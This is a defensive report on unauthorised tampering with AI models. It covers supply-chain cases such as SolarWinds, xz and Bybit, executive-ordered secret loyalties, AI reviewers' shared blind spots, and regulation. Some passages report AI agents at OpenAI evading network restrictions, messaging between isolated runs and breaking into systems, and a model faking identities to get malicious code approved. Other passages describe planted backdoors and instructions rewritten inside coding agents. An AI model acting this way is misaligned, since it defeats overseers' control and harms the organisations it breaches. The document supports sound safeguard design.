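Tampering can also happen after a tool is released. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a bundle that people install to remove restrictions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Haiou also rewrites the instructions that the agent trusts, so that the agent advertises another company's AI service in later sessions. Check Point, the security company that found Haiou, calls this "prompt adware". OpenAI's reviewers and signatures do not cover such a change because it happens on the user's computer. Anti-malware software may also ignore the altered files because they contain ordinary language.

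Attackers can also tamper with a model through the hardware it runs on. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, October 2026) reported on research into such attacks on major AI models. The researchers demonstrated the attack themselves, so their work does not show that anyone has used it against the public. But a developer that reviews every change to its data, code and prompts would still have no approval record for a change made through a chip.

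### Valid signatures on bad software

The best-known attack on a software supply chain, which did not involve AI, was on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software many large organisations used to manage their networks. Spies whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds in 2019 and put a small program on the server that built Orion. The program waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended.

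Developers who read the source code saw only the clean file. SolarWinds signed the finished update with its own key, so customers' computers correctly confirmed that it came from SolarWinds. Starting in March 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed it. The spies used it to break further into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies.

In the SolarWinds attack, code review, signing and customers' checks shared a weakness, because all three depended on the build server to turn the approved code into the finished program faithfully. The company later began building its software in separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to alter every build in the same way to avoid detection. This would be much harder for an AI developer, because training runs are difficult to repeat exactly.

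A customer, the security company FireEye, discovered the attack in December 2020, when the Orion update had been in use for nearly nine months. Its staff noticed that an employee's account had registered a second phone for multi-factor authentication. They called the employee, who had not registered it. Investigators then traced the intruder back to the update and uncovered an operation against thousands of organisations.

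The attacker in the xz Utils case had legitimate authority to release the software. xz Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send useful fixes. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the volunteer to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions.

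The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that, on some Linux systems, would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Jia Tan had stored most of the harmful code in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged releases, so people reading the repository would not have found it. The signatures on the releases were valid because Jia Tan was entitled to sign them.

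Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on database software, found the backdoor by accident while investigating why SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings on 29 March, when the first bad version was about five weeks old. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most servers run, because the people who maintain those wait before accepting new software. That delay gave Freund time to find the backdoor before most users were exposed.

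Jia Tan could write, approve and release a change alone. Fernhill could prevent this by giving those jobs to three people, but someone willing to do two years of useful work might also win over a second approver. Software can now help with this kind of deception. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes a 2026 case in which an AI model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

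### Several signatures, one display

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a digital wallet that released money only if several people signed. On 21 February 2025, three of them signed what looked like a routine transfer. The transaction actually gave thieves control of the wallet, and they stole about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The thieves had changed the code of the wallet's web interface two days before the theft, without stealing anyone's signing key. They did this by taking over the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the interface. The new code checked whose wallet was in use. For Bybit, it displayed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction for signature. It behaved normally for everyone else, so Safe's other customers would have seen nothing wrong.

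A fourth or fifth signer looking at the same page would have added almost no protection, as with any safeguards that share a cause of failure. The signers used separate hardware devices that could show data from the real transaction, but that data was technical and hard to interpret, so in practice everyone relied on the web page. Fernhill might make the same mistake if its reviewers saw a readable summary on one screen and only a 64-character hash on another. A second display helps only if an approver can understand it and compare it with the first.

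### Checks that nobody made

In August 2007 the US Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. All twelve missiles for one flight should have carried dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones.

The crews that stored, moved, loaded and flew the missiles were all required to check them, but none found the mistake. The storage and transport crews did not make the required inspections, and before take-off a member of the flight crew looked only at the missiles under one wing, which did have dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next morning. Staff there discovered the warheads that evening, about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage.

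The four safeguards in Minot's rules gave hardly any protection in practice, even though nobody was trying to deceive the crews and the warheads were visible to anyone who looked in the right place. If the crews had checked independently, even fairly carelessly, at least one would probably have found the warheads. But each crew may have relied on the others to look, as nurses sometimes do when they double-check a dose.

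Software can block a model's release until someone has recorded each test, which would prevent the simplest form of this failure, but someone could still record a test without running it. Fernhill could instead have the test system sign its own results, and require the release system to verify that signature against the model's hash.

### Attempts that failed

In 2003 the programmers of Linux kept their main source code in one system and a public copy in another. An intruder got into the copy and added two lines that looked like a routine error check. Because one equals sign was missing, the lines would have given complete control of a computer to any user who knew how to trigger them.

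A careful reader might well have missed the flaw, but Larry McVoy, whose company ran the main system, noticed that the copy contained a change with no matching entry in the original. Other programmers then worked out what the lines did. The discovery took about a day, and the main source code was never affected. The comparison exposed the change without anyone having to recognise the flaw first, and it worked because the intruder controlled only one of the two records.

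PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, had a similar near miss in March 2021. Somebody added a backdoor to its source code under the names of two of its leading developers and described the change as a typo fix. Volunteers who routinely read new changes found it within hours, before it appeared in any release. The project then moved its code to GitHub and required multi-factor authentication for people who could edit it.

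These attackers had already got past access control, and the PHP change had no prior approval. The later safeguards held because someone the attackers didn't control looked at the changes before they reached users. Amazon also had a few days between the attacker's proposal and its release, but nobody used them to check the change.

Cloudflare's hardware keys also held in 2022, after three employees had given away their passwords.

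### The cases by cause

The table groups the cases by the main reason each change got through. "Bypassed" means that the attacker got around a safeguard. "Shared dependency" means that several safeguards relied on the same person or equipment. "Uncovered path" means that the change took a route with no effective safeguard, and "skipped check" means that somebody didn't make a check they should have made.

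| Main cause | Case | What let the change through | What revealed it | Time before discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | Grok, May 2025 | Someone circumvented prompt review; xAI did not say how | Users saw strange replies | Less than a day |
| Bypassed | Amazon Q, 2025 | A token with too many permissions, then an automatic release | Outside researchers | Six days to the report, seven to the clean version |
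| Bypassed, then caught | Linux, 2003 | An intruder edited a copy of the code | A comparison with the original | About a day |
| Bypassed, then caught | PHP, 2021 | An intruder used two developers' names | Volunteers reading new changes | Hours |
| Shared dependency | SolarWinds, 2020 | Review and signing both relied on one build server | A customer investigating its own break-in | Nearly nine months |
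| Shared dependency | xz Utils, 2024 | One trusted person could write, approve and release | An outsider investigating slow logins | About five weeks |
| Shared dependency | Bybit, 2025 | All the signers relied on one web interface | The loss of the money | Two days after the interface changed |
| Uncovered path | Grok, July 2025 | An update brought old code back into use | Offensive public posts | 16 hours |
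| Uncovered path | ByteDance, 2024 | An intern could interfere with other people's training jobs | An engineer who happened to see altered code | About ten days by Tian's account, over four months by his colleagues' |
| Skipped check | Grok, February 2025 | An employee asked nobody for confirmation | Users reading the prompt | Not published |
| Skipped check | Beijing deletion, 2024 | Nobody disabled an old login | Operations staff | Over 17 hours |
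| Skipped check | Minot, 2007 | Several crews did not inspect the missiles properly | Staff at the destination | About 36 hours |

Some of these labels are debatable. The xz script was also on an uncovered path, because it was missing from the code that reviewers could read. Until xAI explains more about its review process, the May incident could belong in almost any row. The July update is even harder to classify, because xAI may have reviewed the old code and failed to see the danger.

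Different causes of failure need different fixes. Adding a safeguard is the obvious fix when no existing one covers a path. It would have helped less at Bybit, unless the new safeguard used a different display, or at Minot, where crews were already skipping the checks they had. At SolarWinds, a second build would have helped more than a second signature.

Discovery was slowest where the attacker had corrupted the systems that engineers would normally use to look for a fault, as happened at SolarWinds and, if the colleagues are right, at ByteDance. The source files looked clean and the training logs looked normal. In both cases the answer came from somewhere the attacker had overlooked or not altered, such as an employee's phone or the login records of a particular machine.

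### The cases that nobody publishes

People outside the organisation responsible found at least five of the ten changes that got through. Published incidents are a poor sample of all attempts, so this is weak evidence that internal safeguards rarely work or that the public is the best monitor.

Suppose people make 100 attempts to change AI models without permission. Approvers stop 90, tests stop another six, and four reach users, who notice three. If companies don't disclose the attempts they stopped, the public record contains only the three changes that users noticed. In all three, approval and testing failed and users caught the problem, even though approval stopped 90% of all attempts and users missed a quarter of the changes that reached them.

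No one can calculate a miss rate from a list of incidents, but a single incident can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible and show how it happened. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, a malicious update carried a valid signature.

Companies may keep quiet about an attempt they stopped because publishing it could embarrass them, expose an employee to accusations the company cannot prove, or teach the next attacker. The public learned about the Minot incident because officers told a newspaper. Open-source projects such as Linux, PHP and xz supply many of the best-documented cases partly because strangers can examine their code and records, and not necessarily because attackers prefer them.

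The record also over-represents changes that are easy to notice. Grok's replies about South Africa appeared under thousands of people's posts, whereas a model that gives slightly worse code to one customer might never attract attention. Recent long-lasting attacks are missing because they are still hidden. A list of major supply-chain attacks drawn up in November 2020 would have left out SolarWinds, although the compromised update had been in use since March. This may partly explain why most of the AI cases from 2025 were short.

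Even a published account may be one-sided. xAI has an interest in blaming an individual or old code, and ByteDance in playing down the damage to its official projects. Tian has an interest in making the interference sound brief, and his former colleagues in showing how much harm they suffered. The court's award establishes that he broke his contract, but not which account of those four months is right.

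More disclosure would help. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting worrying behaviour by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). The process might not cover an employee's attempt to alter a model. Insider cases that become public can also be more about protecting secrets than preventing tampering. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information after an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI.

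Aviation offers a model for sharing reports of failed attempts. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near-accidents from pilots and air traffic controllers, and published them with names removed. An attacker like Ruth would never file such a report, but Daniel could report a batch he had refused, and an engineer could report a release that nearly went out unsigned. If several AI companies pooled their reports, they could begin to count the changes each safeguard stopped as well as the ones that got through. They would still need to plant test changes to estimate how many went undetected.

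## Who can refuse a change made by an executive or an AI system?

Daniel can reject Ruth's batch at little risk because she has no say over his job. Refusing a change from Nora, Fernhill's chief executive, is riskier because she does have that power. Fernhill's AI systems have no power over him, but they write more changes than he could read. Two-party approval works poorly in both cases because it relies on an approver who is free to refuse and has time to read the changes.

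### Changes ordered from the top

Suppose Nora secretly owns part of a small database company and wants Fernhill's assistant to recommend its product. She asks an engineer for a few hundred training examples that do this, tells Daniel they are for a confidential partnership and says she needs his approval today. She does all this without stealing a password or touching a checkpoint. Nora decides Daniel's pay, and he must either accept her explanation or challenge it.

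Executives can override controls and pressure reviewers, and Banerjee and Aarne expect them to be most tempted to tamper with a model after a sudden jump in what AI can do. A chief executive with a secretly loyal model could then use it to shape policy or public debate. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. None of these frauds involved an AI model, but Volkswagen's resembled a backdoor because its cars ran software that recognised official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them.

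Adding more of Nora's employees as approvers helps less than it seems to. Suppose an approver normally agrees to a bad change 2% of the time, and pressure from Nora raises this to 50% for anyone whose career depends on her. If they decided independently, two such approvers would both agree 25% of the time, and five would all agree 3.1% of the time. A single approver whom she cannot dismiss, and who still agrees to a bad change only 2% of the time, gives better protection than all five. In practice, the employees' decisions would not be independent, because Nora can pressure all of them.

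*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), considers a far more extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. It identifies three dangers: AI workers that are loyal to an institution's leaders, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends. It notes that traditional coups need many human conspirators, whereas one that relied on AI might need only a few people.

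These scenarios are hypothetical and depend on AI systems with very advanced abilities. But the point about conspirators also applies to Nora's much smaller scheme. She currently needs someone to write the examples, someone to approve them and someone to release the model, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. If AI systems did all three jobs and obeyed her, she would not need anyone else's agreement.

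### Approvers whom the requester cannot dismiss

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several outside parties. Someone must then be able to enforce the rules against the people who run the company.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that every consequential decision have a named owner and a challenger whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. The company would record the challenge before acting, so that objections are not recorded only when it is too late. An outside supervisor would see the full record, but the public summary would leave out the challenger's name so that a junior employee could object more safely. If the owner overrode a warning, the owner's name would be public. The proposal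 is modelled on the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the supervisor to have the authority to stop a decision. At most AI laboratories today, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They suggest that companies start by publishing who holds each power, and leave contracts and laws for later. They also ask companies to say whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop, because an untested power may not work when someone needs it.

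Fernhill could build this into its release system. A board committee, rather than Nora, would appoint and dismiss the people who approve changes requested by senior staff. Releasing a model would also require a signature from a key held by an outside firm. The firm would sign after checking that the approvals and test results were in order and that the model's hash matched them, but it would not judge whether the product was good.

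This arrangement still has weak points. Nora may have chosen most of the board, and the outside firm may want to keep Fernhill as a client. An administrator who can remove the requirement for the outside key can defeat the whole arrangement, so any change to the release rules needs the same protection as a change to the model.

### The owner's right to decide, and emergencies

One objection to these controls is that a company's leaders are entitled to decide what its product does. If Nora openly decides that the assistant should recommend Fernhill's own hosting service, she is making a business decision, and Daniel has no obvious right to block it just because he prefers a rival. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations. News networks have editorial policies, and social media companies decide which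 posts to remove.

Whether a change is authorised depends on how someone made it, not on what it does, which makes it easier for approvers to refuse one. Daniel can refuse Nora's examples without an opinion about databases, as long as he knows that she hid their purpose, or her shares, from people who should have been told under Fernhill's rules. A real partnership might have to stay confidential for a while, but Nora could still disclose it to the board committee and the outside firm. Approvers can therefore insist on proper procedure without having the power to run the company.

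Another objection is that leaders must sometimes act before anyone can convene a committee. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) addresses the same problem for automated security systems, which may have to respond to an attack within seconds. An accountable person decides in advance which actions the system may take immediately and within what limits. These actions must be reversible, and someone reviews them afterwards. All other actions either require approval first or are unavailable to the system.

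The same approach would suit people making urgent fixes. Fernhill might let an on-call engineer roll the model back to a recently approved version without a second approver. Rolling back can be slow, as OpenAI found in April 2025, so the engineer could also add a few lines to the system prompt, which would expire after 24 hours unless two people approved them. Nobody could use the override to install new weights or restore a version with a known fault.

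A hostile prompt could still do a lot of harm in a day. Each override should therefore immediately send the exact change to people outside the chain of command, such as the board committee and the outside firm, and Nora should not be able to remove them as recipients. The alert does not delay the response to a real emergency. It works only if overrides are rare, since people who receive forty alerts a month will probably stop reading them.

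### When AI systems write the changes

AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025 (cited in Banerjee and Aarne). People have not become equally fast at reading code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. In one project, a developer using an AI agent submitted as many changes in three days as in the previous three years without one.

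The AI author may also have aims that its developer did not intend. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats such a system as an insider because it has authorised access that it could misuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents broke into systems rather than changing a model, but agents that can do this might also be able to alter the data or code they work on.

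Fernhill can limit each agent's access, as it does for people and other software, and stop any agent from approving its own work. Finding someone to review all the agents' work is harder. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine changes, and many other companies use one AI system to check another.

### Why related models miss the same flaws

An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, even if nobody has tampered with either. If both learned from public programs that contain the same weakness, the writer may reproduce it and the reviewer may accept it because such code usually looks that way. Ghanem calls what they have in common a "shared generative substrate", which includes their training data, base model, training method, company and surrounding tools. Using a reviewer from another company changes some of these, but both companies probably trained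 on much of the same public code.

Ghanem applies Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula to an author and a reviewer. If the reviewer tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the author tends to make them, more flaws get through than if the two were independent. Fernhill could measure this with a ratio that Ghanem proposes, which divides the actual rate at which flaws get through by the rate expected under independence. Suppose the author makes a flaw in 4% of tasks, and the reviewer misses 25% of flaws that other people have planted. The expected rate would then be 1% of tasks. If flaws actually get through in 2.5%, the ratio is 2.5, which means the reviewer misses the author's flaws two and a half times as often as the planted ones. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Fernhill would have to measure the ratio again whenever it updated either model.

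Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this ratio across the writing, defence and testing of software together. The largest studies of shared errors use multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given one third. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

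Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. If this pattern continues, a developer that replaces both author and reviewer with better models will see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to both models.

The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong (their joint miss rate). Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than a third of the time too. But the agreement matters when one model grades another, because a grader that would choose the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

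In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway from 82% to 100%, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are.

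Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate the other models were. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a larger Meta model, although the Meta model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. The researchers also found that more capable models' mistakes were more alike.

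### How well AI systems review code

Some newer experiments that test code review directly suggest that models are too lenient with their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), researchers tested ten models from three families. Models rated a proposed change as more correct and less risky when it was presented as their own, and they approved more insecure changes. Approvals of insecure code rose most when the change appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation.

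*Style, Not Self* (2026) gives a less worrying explanation for part of this preference. When Claude Haiku compared its own code with that of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, without knowing who had written which, it chose its own 75% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's code in about 64% of the same pairs. Claude mostly seemed to like code with written explanations, which its own programs usually had. After the researchers made the style of the programs uniform, Claude showed no significant preference for its own work. Fernhill could therefore remove some bias with little effort by starting the reviewer in a fresh conversation, hiding the author and standardising the style of the code, though this would not help with flaws that neither model recognises.

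Models also differ greatly in how well they review their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined models that converted programs from an old version of Python to a newer one. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in the old version and 2.5 in the newer one, so converted code can still run but produce different results. Models that reviewed their own conversions caught about 68% of such changes. One model caught every change it had introduced, but another approved all of its own. Several correctly explained how division differed and then said the program behaved the same.

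In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that an AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one review with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside model may have helped either because it was more capable or because it was different. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on which models are paired. A second look at its own drafts helped OpenAI's Codex but not Claude, perhaps because Claude had already checked more of its work while writing.

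Shen and colleagues tested newer models on a harder set of changes. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. Fifty-five of the changes were wrong but had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. The most capable model accepted 67% of the wrong changes at its lowest effort setting and 45% at its highest. None of the nine combinations of model and effort accepted a smaller share.

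On these figures, the best reviewer would remove a little over half of the errors the ordinary tests missed. The true share may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The share would probably be lower against a deliberate attack, because the Django changes were honest mistakes. Shen and colleagues cite another test in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy when classifying deliberately deceptive security fixes.

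### The case for using AI reviewers anyway

An AI reviewer that misses 45% of wrong changes may still catch more of them than Daniel, who has no time to open most of them. The most expensive model in the Django experiment cost about nine cents a review, and it does not get tired.

Models can also recognise flaws that they failed to avoid. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models asked to look for security problems in 89 vulnerable programs they had written identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs for comparison, so it does not show how often the models would raise a false alarm. Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, along with 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

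Suppose Fernhill's AI systems write 1,000 changes a week, ten of them bad. An AI reviewer flags half of the bad ones and wrongly flags 9% of the good ones, which is roughly how Shen and colleagues' reviewers performed. Daniel would have about 94 flagged changes to read. If he recognises four out of five of the bad changes he reads, he would catch four of the ten. If he read 94 changes chosen at random, he would catch fewer than one on average. The AI reviewer is therefore useful even if it misses many bad changes, as long as nobody treats its approval as proof that a change is safe.

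Fernhill could still require a person to approve every change to training data, weights, the system prompt or the release system. That person should reach a judgement before seeing the AI reviewer's. Ghanem warns that people who read a machine's verdict first lose much of their independence, like the nurses who heard a colleague's answer before checking a dose.

Ordinary security tools can add a different kind of check. A program that searches code for a known type of memory error follows fixed rules, so it does not rely on what a language model has learned to treat as normal code. But it detects only the faults its designers included. It would not detect that the assistant recommends the chief executive's database, and an AI reviewer might also miss this if Fernhill's written requirements never mention conflicts of interest. Ghanem therefore leaves three jobs to people: deciding what the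 system should do, answering for the result, and being able to stop the system. The means of stopping it should not depend on the AI systems involved, because an attacker who has corrupted them may have corrupted every check they carry out.

### What outside rules require

Nora can change most of Fernhill's own rules, but not the law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains one way to meet them. In September 2026, six companies also signed an accord with the White House.

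| Rule | Is it binding? | What it requires that bears on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for large developers of the most powerful models | A published framework that describes, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models |
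| EU code of practice | Only for companies that choose to sign | A security goal that takes account of insiders, with measures such as background checks and looking for signs of tampering in training data |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, a team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor and review by the board |

SB 53 addresses the right problem but mostly lets developers choose the safeguards. Its wording clearly covers someone who swaps a checkpoint. It applies less clearly to Ruth, who alters the data and lets an approved training run change the weights. It does not mention system prompts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but an unauthorised modification of weights counts as one in itself only if it results in death or injury, so a flaw that let thieves empty a bank's accounts might not qualify.

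The law may help more with executives. It protects certain safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report serious dangers. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. These protections do not give staff the power to stop a release.

The EU code's main security commitment covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. Its more detailed measures on insiders cover tampering, and also sabotage by AI models. A company can decline to sign the code and show in another way that it meets the AI Act.

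Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of "multiple layers" of oversight, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors whose reports the boards would review independently, according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026).

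The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

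According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording fits the OpenAI agents' behaviour but does not cover an employee or executive who secretly changes a model, although a company's own standards could cover that too.

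How much an outside auditor can do about Nora depends on who hires them and what they can see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, which is a fair question even though Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and has an interest in the answer. If Nora chooses the auditor and can end the contract, the auditor is in much the same position as Daniel. The board committee could instead appoint the auditor for a fixed term.

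An auditor's level of access also matters. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who see only a model's answers rarely detect a secret loyalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same. Such access could also help auditors choose which updates to examine. Suppose Fernhill makes 1,000 updates a year and three of them are Nora's secret ones. An auditor who examines 60 at random has a 17% chance of including at least one of the three. An auditor who examines every update that a senior executive requested or pushed through with an override would include all three, provided the log is accurate.

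### Changes to the rules themselves

Nora can also change Fernhill's rules before she changes the model. If she removes the requirement for a second approver, she can add her examples without breaking any rule. An auditor who compares the company's conduct with its current rules will find nothing wrong. Outsiders therefore need to know when a developer weakens its published commitments.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of these revisions, the developer had published some account of what it changed, but those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the 392 significant changes. For about half of the changes not clearly identified, the account mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. For the other half, or 30% of all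 significant changes, the account gave no indication of the change.

Three-quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. A later version dropped the doubling and the dates, while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate document without mentioning this in its account of the revision.

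Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything. People who write a summary may describe the new measures they are proud of and overlook the details. An important limitation is that Zhu designed the coding rules and made the final decisions, and only AI models checked the results. They often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment held up better.

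Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both requirements with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes, and proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, would also show each change. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, the revision from version 2.2 to 3.0.

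Even a list can miss a change if a developer edits the file without announcing a new version. Zhu found nine cases of a company replacing a framework's text at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them significant. Fernhill could prevent this by publishing the hash of its framework in the same public log as its models and requiring the outside firm's signature on any new version. Nora could still propose removing the second approver, but she would have to do so openly and before adding her examples.
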